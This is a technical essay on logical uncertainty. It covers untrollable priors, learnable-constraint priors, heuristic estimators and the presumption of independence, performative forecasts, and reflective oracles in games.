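A small example shows the difference. Suppose x and its negation each have a weight of 0.1, and ten other sentences, t₁ to t₁₀, and their negations each have a weight of 0.04. These weights add up to 1 if the weights of all other sentences are small enough to ignore. The troll announces that x implies t₁, then that x implies t₂, and so on. Under Eisenstat's prior, each announcement creates one new way for x to fail. After the first announcement, for example, x can no longer join the list if the negation of t₁ is drawn before either t₁ or x. The right-hand column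 below gives the chance that x still gets onto the list. The middle column shows a reasoner for whom every announcement halves the odds of x.

| Implications announced | Probability of x when each one halves the odds | Probability of x under Eisenstat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 26.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17.5% |

Further announcements can't take the right-hand column below 10% unless they settle x. As long as the announced sentences don't decide x, x can still go on the list, and the next draw will be x with probability at least 0.1. (Throwing back contradictory sentences can only increase that chance.) The same argument applies to the negation of x, so the probability of x can't rise above 90%. In general, whatever theorems the troll picks, an undecided sentence has a probability between its own weight and 1 minus the weight of its negation.

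The draws also let a program compute the probabilities to any desired accuracy. In the example, each draw has at least a 20% chance of being x or its negation, so after 21 draws the chance that x is still unsettled is below 1%. A program that follows the possible lists that far can compute the probability of x to within a percentage point.

### Why the probabilities settle

Demski's post *An Untrollable Mathematician* also contains a proof that the probabilities converge. Bounds alone don't guarantee this, since the probabilities could move back and forth between them forever. A reader of the post supplied a tidier version of the proof's main step.

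Suppose x has a weight of 0.1, and we want its probability to stop moving by more than one percentage point. Choose a finite collection of sentences that includes x and its negation, such that all sentences outside it have a combined weight below 0.0005. While x is unsettled, each draw is more than 200 times as likely to be x as an outside sentence, so the chance that an outside sentence joins the list before x is settled is below half a per cent.

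Apart from that small chance, the probability of x depends only on the logical relations within the collection. There are finitely many ways to label its sentences true or false, and announcements can only rule some of them out, so eventually they stop ruling out any more. After that, no theorem changes the probability of x by as much as one point. A new theorem that links x to a sentence y outside the collection makes almost no difference, because x will almost certainly be settled before y is drawn.

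The limiting probabilities depend only on which sentences are eventually announced, not on their order. If every theorem of PA is eventually announced, the probability of each theorem converges to 1, and the limiting probabilities are coherent. This doesn't conflict with the fact that no program can compute coherent probabilities over PA, because the limiting probabilities are only limit-computable.

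### Tiny weights and little learning

The protection is much weaker than an example with weights of 0.1 suggests. Since the weights add up to 1, fewer than a thousand sentences can have weights above 1/1,000. If the weights came from picking symbols at random from an alphabet of twenty, a particular sentence fifty symbols long would have a weight of about 10⁻⁶⁵. A troll could then move that sentence's probability almost anywhere between 0 and 1, though not back and forth for ever. One reader objected that the prior therefore protects only a finite set of favoured sentences. That set would also have to include some sentences and exclude others that seem essentially alike, such as the statements that 1, 2, 3 and so on each have some property.

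Another reader asked whether the probability of an unproved sentence then means anything. The reply was that it isn't arbitrary, because it still comes from a single distribution over lists without plain contradictions, and that it does converge. That answers the question but is little help to someone who has to act before all the theorems have been proved. The convergence proof doesn't bound how long convergence takes, and the collection it uses would be enormous for a sentence of weight 10⁻⁶⁵.

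Demski also acknowledged that the prior learns few patterns. Suppose a program has printed a thousand sentences and all of them have turned out to be theorems. A mathematician would begin to trust the next one. Under Eisenstat's prior, the thousand successes do not change the new sentence's probability unless truth tables connect them with it, because the draws always use the same weights. Similarly, if a reasoner believes a box holds red and blue blocks and a troll shows it only blue ones, the reasoner still expects the next block to follow the original proportions.

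This rigidity also defeats the troll. The chance of drawing x next never falls below its weight, however many implications the troll has announced. A prior that learned what sort of sentence to expect would lose that guarantee. Demski still regarded a different kind of reasoner, the logical inductor, as the gold standard for logical uncertainty. It puts prices on sentences, and no efficient trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profit against those prices. It isn't strictly Bayesian, and a troll can't manipulate it either. Demski hoped that other simple ways of drawing sentences would turn out to have more of its good properties.

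### Appel's learnable constraints

In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018), Appel tried to design a prior that learns which sources to trust. An older prior of Demski's could already do something similar. It sampled whole programs instead of single sentences, and each program could add an endless list of sentences, so a program with a good record gained credibility for the sentences it had yet to print. But nobody could know how long to wait for a program that might print a sentence x, and until it did, the probability of x remained uncertain by as much as that program's weight.

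Appel replaces programs that print sentences with programs that check them. A checker reads the list so far and accepts or rejects it within a fixed time limit. Eisenstat's rule against plain contradictions is one such checker. "Trust program M" can be another, which rejects any list that contains both "M prints s" and "not s". The new prior builds its list as follows:

1. Draw a checker at random. Add it to the pool if it keeps to the time limit and accepts the list at every stage so far.
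2. Draw a sentence s, and have every checker in the pool test the list with s added and the list with "not s" added. Remove any checker that runs over time or rejects both.
3. Compare the total weight of the checkers that accept only s with the total weight of those that accept only "not s". Choose between the two sentences at random, in proportion to these weights.
4. Add the chosen sentence to the list, remove the checkers that rejected it, and start again.

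When the reasoner updates on real theorems, a checker that expresses a true regularity stays in the pool. Every checker that disagrees with it about the next theorem is removed, so the total weight of the checkers that are wrong about the next theorem should shrink towards zero. This is why step 3 uses the weights. If a fair coin settled each disagreement instead, the reasoner would keep getting half of them wrong forever, because there are always new checkers that fit all the past cases but disagree about the next one.

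The scheme might also remove an unrealistic feature of Eisenstat's prior. A truth-table test rules out uncertainty about logic puzzles made only of "and", "or" and "not", but people are often unsure whether such a puzzle with 300 unknowns, and so 2³⁰⁰ possible assignments, has a solution. Appel suggests that weaker checkers could allow this uncertainty and still lead to coherent beliefs in the end.

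However, Appel offers most of these properties as informed guesses without proofs, and an update to the post reports a serious difficulty. A weak checker can accept a list that it then has no way to extend. Suppose it rejects any list that contains a, b, "a and b together imply not-s", and s, but doesn't check further ahead. It may accept a list to which neither s nor "not-s" can be added without breaking its own rule, and the scheme then removes the checker. A reasoner that thinks this through will come to the strange belief that a law of logic will one day stop holding, even if it has always held so far.

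Appel considered letting the list stop when this happens and rescaling the remaining probabilities, and thought a program could still approximate the result, though only with very loose bounds. Another problem had no proposed solution. The calculations require either s or "not s" to be drawn within a known number of steps, but a reasoner may have good reason to expect that nobody will announce either one for an astronomically long time, and the prior can't easily represent that expectation. Appel thought it was hard in this framework to combine predictions about which sentences are true with predictions about which ones will appear.

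### A speaker who lists every theorem

Demski returned to the subject in March 2020 with an argument that combining the two is not just hard. He labelled it "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and gave a sketch of a proof. It concerns a listener who hears a speaker make one claim after another, and it says that the listener can't satisfy all of these conditions:

- **Rich hypotheses.** The listener gives some positive probability to every pattern of claims that a program could produce.
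- **Trust.** The listener distinguishes "X" from "the speaker claims X at time t", and gives X probability 1 if the speaker claims it.
- **No plain contradiction.** The probabilities of a sentence and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- **Computable beliefs.** A program can work out the listener's probabilities.

One program lists all the theorems of PA by checking every possible proof in turn. Let H be the hypothesis that the speaker is reading out this list. By the first condition, H has some positive probability, say 1 in 1,000. Suppose H is true, and that if it were false, each claim would have had a 50% chance of matching the list. Ten matching claims multiply the odds of H by 1,024, from 1:999 to 1,024:999, so its probability becomes about 50.6%. If the rival hypotheses predict the claims better than that, it takes more claims, but enough of them will always raise the probability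 of H above one half.

If H is true, the speaker will eventually claim every theorem. The listener must therefore give a probability of at least 50.6% to the speaker eventually claiming any given theorem. Because the listener trusts the speaker, the listener must also give the theorem itself at least 50.6%, even if nobody has mentioned it yet. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so by the third condition a refutable sentence has a probability of at most 49.4%. A program that computed the listener's probabilities to within half a percentage point could then separate the theorems of PA from the refutable sentences, which is impossible.

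One commenter asked why the listener couldn't accept H and still be wrong about what the theorems are. The listener might give a 1% chance to the speaker's ever claiming T and a 99% chance to the speaker's claiming "not T", although T is a theorem. Demski replied that such a listener breaks the trust condition. H implies that the speaker will claim T, so a listener who gives H a probability above one half must give at least that probability to the speaker's claiming T. A listener who trusts the speaker must then give T itself a probability above one half. The reply is correct, but the argument requires the listener to do more than avoid plain contradictions. The listener must see everything that H implies about the speaker's future claims, which is logical omniscience about a program that never stops.

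The commenter then doubted that filtered evidence had anything to do with the problem, which seemed to come from having to know everything that an endless process will ever produce, whether or not the speaker is honest. Demski answered that none of the conditions causes trouble on its own. A listener can have a perfect model of the speaker and run it to predict the next claim, or the millionth. Trust turns the belief that the speaker will one day claim T into a belief about T itself. But he accepted that, as research, the result would be better described as a limit on how much one can enrich Eisenstat's prior. That description seems fairer, because the speaker in the proof withholds nothing permanently. The difficulty comes from trusting a source that knows more than the listener can compute, rather than from selection.

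Demski also said that he had no practical example of the failure. *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* (2023) offers one. News sources fall into two camps, each trying to persuade the reader, who doesn't know which sources are reliable. A reader persuaded by one camp will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's unbelievable, even though both camps include reliable sources that accurately report a selected part of the same events. The selection does matter here, but the obstacle is milder than in Demski's argument, where no amount of computing time would be enough for the listener. If thirty sources may each be reliable or unreliable, the reader has more than a billion combinations to weigh, which is possible with enough computing time.

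### Hypotheses that predict only part of the data

Another commenter blamed the trust condition, which requires every claim the speaker ever makes, over an unlimited future, to be true. The commenter illustrated a weaker condition with a learner, Alice, who deals with two people. Bob asks her yes-or-no questions and rewards correct answers. Carol tells her questions together with their answers. Full trust in Carol would mean assuming that any answer she ever gives to one of Bob's questions is right. The weaker condition covers only the answers that Carol has already given or will give within the next thousand steps. Alice can apply it by simulating Carol a thousand steps ahead.

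An ordinary Bayesian still can't adopt the weaker version, because a Bayesian hypothesis has to assign probabilities to everything the learner will observe. That includes Bob's choice of questions, which may be far too complicated for Alice to predict. The commenter therefore proposed partial hypotheses, which make predictions about only some of the data. One example is "Carol's answers within the next thousand steps are right." If Alice learns this together with a simulation of Carol, she can correctly answer every question that Carol has taught her or will teach her within that time, without predicting what Bob will ask next.

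Partial hypotheses also suit a reasoner that is part of the world it describes, a case Demski and Garrabrant discuss in *Embedded Agency*. They note that Bayesian reasoning starts from a large collection of possible worlds and rules out those that don't fit the observations. A reasoner inside the world is smaller than the world, so it can't hold even one complete and accurate description of it, but it may be able to hold a correct description of some part.

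Demski found the proposal attractive but unsatisfying because Alice can't entertain the thought that Carol's answers are correct. That thought seems very simple, and he compared it to the trust anyone places in a calculator or notepad. Alice can only believe that Carol is honest up to some number of steps. This departs considerably from the usual treatment, in which observing that an honest speaker claims X implies X. He would have preferred a reasoner that could suspect Carol was perfectly honest and then approximate the consequences.

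The commenter replied with a version in which Alice can believe in perfect honesty. Bob and Carol now both ask questions, let Alice answer, and then reveal the right answers. Honesty is now the partial hypothesis that a question has the same answer whoever asks it, and Alice can apply it by remembering what she has heard. She can also learn a second partial hypothesis that simulates Carol as she speaks, and use it to answer Carol's questions.

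But Alice can't learn the combination of the two hypotheses. If Bob asks something new, the combination implies that the answer is whatever Carol will reveal if she ever reaches the same question, and finding that out could take an unlimited search through everything Carol will later reveal. A Bayesian who is certain of two hypotheses is certain of both together, but Alice can rely on each of hers where it applies and still have no answer for Bob.

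## Assuming independence until an argument shows otherwise

Mathematicians often make best guesses about questions that, like Bob's, could take an unlimited search to answer. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes, such as 11 and 13, that differ by 2. But number theorists are confident that there are, and they can estimate how many lie below any large number.

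They get these estimates by treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent random events, although neither is random. Terence Tao described the method in a 2012 blog post. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, ask whether exact rules could capture it. Suppose we have estimates for the averages of two quantities, X and Y, and know of no link between them. We then estimate the average of their product by multiplying:

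E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]

For two events, this means P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B). If somebody later finds a link between them, we revise the estimate. Until then, we have no more reason to guess a positive correlation than a negative one.

For events with an obvious link, Tao's second rule is to allow for that link and then assume independence again. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, an essay by a critic who had worked briefly with Christiano's group at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has an example. A quarter of all numbers are divisible by 4 and a sixth by 6, so independence suggests that 1 in 24 is divisible by both. The true figure is 1 in 12, because both kinds of number are even. Among even numbers, half are divisible by 4 and a third by 6, so assuming independence there gives a sixth of the even numbers, or a twelfth of all numbers.

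### Counting twin primes

A random whole number up to N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime, and so does the number two above it. If the two events are independent, both numbers are prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes up to N.

Small divisors link whether x is prime to whether x + 2 is prime. Independence gives a 1/4 chance that both are odd, but the true chance is 1/2, because x + 2 is odd whenever x is. Correcting for this doubles the estimate. Each number has a 2/3 chance of not being a multiple of 3, so independence gives 4/9 for both. The true chance is 1/3, because x must leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, so the estimate is multiplied by 3/4. The factor is 15/16 for multiples of 5 and 35/36 for multiples of 7, and it gets closer to 1 for larger primes. Together, the corrections multiply the first estimate by about 1.32.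 Counts of actual twin primes appear to agree with the corrected estimate, though nobody has proved it correct.

The estimate grows without limit as N grows. If we also treat different pairs as independent, the probability that there are infinitely many twin primes is 1.

The same reasoning applied to pairs of primes x and x + 1 again gives a first guess of N/(ln N)² and a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs. This conclusion is false. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, and 2 is the only even prime, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

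Christiano and colleagues therefore separate uncertainty due to chance from the possibility that someone will find a link nobody has noticed yet. The method predicts about one twin-prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but there is a 37% chance of finding none, much as 100 rolls of a hundred-sided die might never show a 1. These probabilities cover only chance, so a mathematician betting on the twin prime conjecture would have to make her own allowance for unnoticed links, and the method provides no way to estimate how large it should be.

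### How far the estimates move

Fermat's last theorem shows how much the revisions can vary. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. For n = 4, Christiano and colleagues start with a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. Finding none where the larger of a and b is 6 lowers this to 2.3%. Multiplying a solution's three numbers by the same factor gives another solution, so the cases aren't independent, and allowing for this lowers the chance to 1.4%. Accounting for the uneven spacing of fourth powers and their remainders on division by 5 then raises it to 2.2%. None of these corrections changes the general conclusion, and checking more small cases soon makes a solution very unlikely.

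For n = 3, the method first gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists and predicts about three solutions among numbers up to a million. There are none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The first estimate leaves out a link between solutions. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability falls from 1 to 0.

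Such a drastic reversal is unusual. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power. The independence argument predicts infinitely many exceptions, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988. The smallest exception is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the problems. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without exact rules they can't measure how often equally convincing arguments support false conclusions.

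### What a heuristic estimator has to do

A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess, open to revision. A proof checker also takes a claim and an argument, but it gives no verdict until the argument is a complete proof, whereas an estimator returns a number even with no arguments. The estimator doesn't search for arguments itself, so its output is only as sophisticated as the arguments people give it, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out.

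*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of twenty digits, the sixth after the decimal point in each of √101 through √120. With no further information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so the estimate of the sum is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate is 78, the correct total.

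The 2022 paper asks for six properties:

- **Constants.** The estimate of a fixed number is that number.
- **Linearity.** The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- **Respect for proofs.** For any proof that X is at least 0, there is a matching argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- **Irrelevant arguments.** An argument with no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X alone.
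- **Repetition and order.** Repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing.
- **Presumption of independence.** If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

The conditions on irrelevant arguments and on independence are still informal, because nobody has defined exactly what makes an argument irrelevant or what counts as a reason to suspect a link.

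A simple candidate estimator accepts proofs that a quantity lies between two bounds and returns the midpoint of the tightest bounds so far. Christiano and colleagues show that it fails because it violates linearity. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. Then all anyone can prove about each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) is that it is 0 or 1. The candidate therefore estimates each product at 1/2, and the four estimates add up to 2, although exactly one product is 1 and the true sum is always 1. Presuming that A and B are independent gives an estimate of 1/4 for each product, and these add up to 1.

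### Arguments compared with evidence

The estimate with no arguments acts like a Bayesian prior. When an argument carries out part of a calculation or shows a link, the estimator revises its estimate to account for it, whereas evidence changes a Bayesian prior through a likelihood ratio.

Presuming independence can give a very different estimate from extrapolating from a sample, as an example from ARC shows. Give each whole number up to 2³⁰, about a billion, the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone works out the values of 1,000 of these numbers picked at random and finds 600 pluses and 400 minuses. A statistician would estimate the average over all the numbers at 0.2, assuming the rest are similar to the sample. An estimator that presumes the values are independent, and equally likely to be +1 or −1, still assigns the rest an expected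 average of zero. The 1,000 known values sum to 200, and dividing that by 2³⁰ gives an estimate of about 0.0000002.

Christiano and colleagues call the statistician's inference inductive and the estimator's deductive, and they think realistic reasoning needs both. If twin primes stopped appearing beyond some point, we should eventually stop expecting more, even if the independence argument predicts them. They study deduction separately because they hope it will show why a statement is true, which a sample can't do.

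Repeating an argument must not change the estimate, because the calculation is the same the second time. A Bayesian who conditions twice on the same fact also learns nothing the second time, but she may mistake the repeat for new evidence, as can happen with copied results. A heuristic estimator works from a set of arguments, so a repeated argument counts only once.

The two kinds of reasoning should have one more thing in common. Like the Monty Hall player, a Bayesian shouldn't be able to predict which way new evidence will move her estimate. The 2024 paper asks the same of estimators. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set taken from Π. Then

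G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

In the digits example, the estimator's present estimate is 90, so its prediction of its own estimate after the proof for √101 should also be 90. According to the paper, a programmer could meet this requirement trivially by adding a special rule for questions about the estimator's own output, which would make the equation true without improving any estimate.

### Valid arguments that make an estimate worse

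A correct argument can make an estimate less accurate, even though a correct proof never makes a proof checker less accurate. Suppose we know only that A, B and C are each +1 or −1, so we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

That can happen by bad luck in an unbiased search, but someone who chooses which arguments to reveal can distort the estimate much more. If a sum has 100 terms, half of them +1 and half −1, he can reveal only the positive ones and bring the estimate to 50 when the answer is 0. With some infinite sums, he can push the estimate as high or as low as he likes, however many terms he has already revealed, as a troll can with theorems. For example, if the terms are 1/x^(2/3) with random signs, the whole sum is almost certainly finite, but the positive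 terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms to minus infinity.

Hearing arguments from both sides doesn't always make an estimate more accurate. Suppose a third of the terms in a sum are +2 and the rest are −1, so that they average zero. If two debaters take turns revealing terms, one choosing +2s and the other −1s, each round raises the estimate by 1. With 300 terms, the estimate reaches 100 after 100 rounds, although the true sum is 0. With infinitely many terms, the debate can drive the estimate to infinity. Proving bounds on a quantity doesn't guarantee that its estimate will converge either. Christiano and colleagues construct a quantity that must lie between −1 and 1, but whose estimate someone can swing almost from one end of that range to the other forever.

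The natural remedy is to account for how the arguments were chosen, as the Monty Hall player accounts for how the host chose which door to open. If an advocate has offered his strongest argument, the absence of a stronger one is also evidence. But a heuristic estimator has no model of who chose its arguments, so it can't make this correction. Christiano and colleagues think the failure to converge affects only badly behaved quantities. Their project depends on this, because they want an estimator that settles quickly on a reasonable answer and stays there.

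### The search for an estimator

In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best attempt, cumulant propagation, has all of them except respect for proofs. It works through a calculation step by step, tracking averages, correlations and more complicated relationships among several quantities. The arguments determine which relationships it tracks, and it treats the others as zero.

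Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation is 0.9 between X and Y and between Y and Z. Nobody has worked out the correlation between X and Z, so the method sets it to 0. Its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square can't be negative. Using 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing correlation gives a sensible 0.42. For more complicated relationships, the team knew of no repair that didn't make the method exponentially slower. Replacing negative answers with 0 would lose information, and a simple version of this fix would break linearity.

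The 2024 paper tried a different standard, accuracy, which concerns average errors over a known range of problems. An accurate estimator's errors must be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors, so nobody could use them to improve its estimates. For products of correlated quantities that follow a bell curve, the authors proved that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle. They conjecture that the same barrier applies to every accurate estimator. Approximate accuracy is achievable under some assumptions about the predictors, but the general case remains open.

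There might also be surprising facts that no argument of this kind explains. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave remainder 3 slightly more often than remainder 1 when divided by 4. Mathematicians now have a good heuristic explanation, but they can prove the pattern only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

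*A computational no-coincidence principle* turns Gowers's idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which scramble strings of bits without losing information. For a circuit on 30 bits, about a million input strings end in ten zeros. A random scrambling would send about 1,024 of them to strings that also end in ten zeros, and the chance that it would send none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits send none, such as the one that flips every bit. The conjecture is that a fast program can check short explanations for this behaviour, accepting at least one for every circuit that behaves this way and none for 99% of random circuits.

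If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists and the conjecture's proposers think is false. The proposers believe the 99% version, though they report that many theoretical computer scientists don't. They also expect it to be unprovable from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out pure coincidence. They proved a similar statement about counting triangles in networks, but decided that the problem was too simple for them to learn much from it.

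*Steelmanning heuristic arguments* began from the suspicion that no single theory covers both proof and statistical estimation. Independence is a useful assumption in both, but that doesn't make them one subject, just as the usefulness of chemistry for studying DNA doesn't make chemistry and information theory one subject. The no-coincidence idea partly changed the author's mind. A circuit might always output 0 because it searches for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis and there are none, or because each of its outputs depends on only a few inputs. A full account of such circuits would need proofs for the first kind and statistics for the second. This is a good reason to look for a combined theory, but it doesn't show that one exists. The author still expects any sufficiently ambitious version to fail, because some truths have no proof and cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's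 behaviour.

ARC has since concentrated on the more modest goal of matching the accuracy of random sampling, on average, without sampling. It wants such estimators mainly to predict neural network failures that are too rare to show up in tests. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a staff member's overview, reports success for simple networks with random weights, where a form of cumulant propagation reaches a given average error with less computation than sampling. This is progress, but random weights are the case in which presuming independence should work best. For networks with structure that would have to be pointed out in an argument, the staff member admits that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem.

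David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little over a year, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical of the agenda. One difficulty raised in the discussion of his posts is how to divide limited effort among possible explanations. An explanation must cover the rare behaviour people worry about, even if that behaviour hardly affects a network's performance, without covering everything else that hardly affects performance.

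It may also be impossible to find the structure from the finished program alone. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble any program so thoroughly that no one could practically learn more from its text than from its inputs and outputs. An argument might then exist that no one could find in a reasonable time. ARC proposes to get around this by watching a network during training and recording each piece of structure as it forms.

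## Programs that predict one another

Anyone can run a program to see what it does, even if its code is thoroughly scrambled. But if the program reads a prediction of its output before acting, or runs a model of the person making the prediction, it may have no fixed output to discover.

In the simplest example, which involves no programs, a radio station announces the probability p of a traffic jam, and some drivers who hear a high number take another road. Suppose the true probability is then 0.9 − 0.6p. Announcing 90% brings it down to 36%, and announcing 10% leaves it at 84%. The only accurate forecast is 56.25%, the solution of p = 0.9 − 0.6p.

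Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, define a forecast that affects its own outcome as accurate if it is a fixed point, meaning that it equals the probability it brings about. The idea goes back to 1954 papers by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Herbert Simon.

The station can find the fixed point by repeatedly replacing its forecast with the true probability that the forecast produces. A forecast of 50% makes the true probability 60%, a forecast of 60% makes it 54%, and the next two values are 57.6% and 55.4%. Each change is 0.6 times the size of the one before, so the forecasts converge to 56.25%.

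*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses two standard theorems to show when this kind of forecast exists. If the probability varies continuously with the forecast, there is at least one fixed point. If a change in the forecast always moves the probability by at most some fixed fraction of that change, there is exactly one.

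There can also be several accurate forecasts. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper forecasts a run on a bank, and depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Under the example's formula for how the forecast affects the probability of a run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. The facts about the bank don't determine which of them the newspaper should print.

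Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast either. Suppose the station pays a penalty of (1 − p)² if there is a jam and p² if there isn't. If the forecast didn't affect traffic, an honest forecast would minimize the expected penalty. Here the expected penalty is lowest at a forecast of 54.5%, which makes the true probability 57.3%. This forecast is slightly wrong, but the error is outweighed because a jam with a probability of 57.3% is a little easier to predict than one with a probability of 56.25%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never accurate, unless it is at the edge of the possible range.

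### When no forecast is accurate

No forecast can be accurate for an event that happens exactly when its forecast is below 0.5. Any forecast below 0.5 makes the event's probability 1, and any other forecast makes it 0, so the forecast never equals the probability it produces. The existence theorem doesn't apply because the probability jumps from 1 to 0 when the forecast reaches 0.5.

Boeken and colleagues recommend forecasting the outcome separately for each way people might react. In their example, the authorities impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. No single number is accurate, but the pair "100% without distancing, 0% with it" is accurate whatever the authorities do. The method works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the reaction and no hidden cause affects both the reaction and the outcome.

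The drawback is that the forecaster no longer gives the probability of many infections. This may not matter to the authorities, who control the reaction, but it matters a great deal when the reaction itself must be predicted, as in a game between two players.

### Programs that run each other

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited computing time, and each has the other's source code. If each program runs the other to see what it chooses before making its own choice, the first runs a copy of the second, which runs a copy of the first, and so on, and neither ever chooses.

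*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) compares this regress to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned. A time limit would end the regress, but one of the programs would have to guess. Programs can also look for proofs about each other instead of running each other.

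Simulating each other would take forever, but the programs would still have a problem if each could predict the other's choice some other way. If the first chose heads, the second would predict this and choose tails. The first would then choose tails too, and the second would switch to heads. In each of the four possible pairs of choices, one program would do better by switching.

Game theorists avoid this by letting players randomise. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. The only equilibrium in matching pennies is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2. This answer is sensible, but it treats the players as a special kind of object, separate from the rest of the world.

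Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, wanted to get the same result from programs that are an ordinary part of each other's environment. Giving the programs a device that solves the halting problem (determining whether a given program ever finishes) isn't enough, because a program with this device can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other programs that have the device.

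### What a reflective oracle must answer

Fallenstein and colleagues let programs flip coins and put questions to a hypothetical device, the oracle. A question consists of a program M, which returns 0 or 1, and a fraction p. It asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. M may itself consult the oracle, and may even ask about M. The oracle is reflective if its answers follow three rules:

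- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is always yes.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the answer is always no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any probabilities.

The oracle draws each random answer afresh, even when the question is the same as before.

If M returns 1 with probability 0.7, the answer is yes for p = 0.6 and no for p = 0.8, and either answer is allowed only at p = 0.7. A program can therefore find the probability to within 0.001 by asking ten questions, each of which halves the range of possible values.

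A stronger version of the rules covers programs that may never finish. Suppose M returns 1 half the time, returns 0 a fifth of the time and otherwise runs for ever. The oracle must answer yes for p below 0.5 and no for p above 0.8, but may give either answer in between. In effect, its answers divide the missing 30% between the two outputs, so every program's output probabilities sum to 1.

The freedom to randomise avoids the most obvious paradox. Let M be a program that asks the oracle whether M returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes, and M would always return 0. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no, and M would always return 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability is exactly 1/2, and every reflective oracle must answer yes to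 this question half the time.

The same reasoning applies to thresholds other than 0.5. If M queries the oracle on whether M's probability of returning 1 is greater than 0.3, then returns 0 on a yes and 1 on a no, that probability must be exactly 0.3. The oracle must therefore return yes 70% of the time.

This program closely resembles the event that happens exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, but that event depended on the forecaster's exact number, whereas M gets only a yes or a no. Even if M queried the oracle 1,001 times and went against the majority answer, its chance of returning 1 would vary continuously with the oracle's chance of answering yes, so it could not skip the consistent value.

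A program that queries the oracle about its own output and then outputs the answer is more like the bank run. The oracle can always answer yes, always answer no, or choose by tossing a fair coin, and all three policies follow the rules. So there are many reflective oracles, and they give different answers about some programs.

### Matching pennies with an oracle

Let x be the probability that the first player chooses heads, and y the probability that the second does. The first player wins with probability y by choosing heads and 1 − y by choosing tails. To compare the two, its program refers to a small auxiliary program that returns 1 with probability

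(expected winnings from heads − expected winnings from tails + 1) / 2

Here this equals (y − (1 − y) + 1) / 2 = y. The first player asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than 1/2 and chooses heads if the answer is yes. The second player wins when the choices differ, so the same formula gives 1 − x for that player.

If y were above 1/2, the first player would always choose heads, so x would be 1. The second player's formula would then give 0, so it would always choose tails and y would be 0, which is a contradiction. If y were below 1/2, the same steps would make y equal 1, which is also a contradiction. So y is exactly 1/2, and a similar argument shows that x is too. The randomness comes from the oracle, as neither player's program contains an instruction to randomise. Neither program loops, because each queries the oracle only once and acts on the answer.

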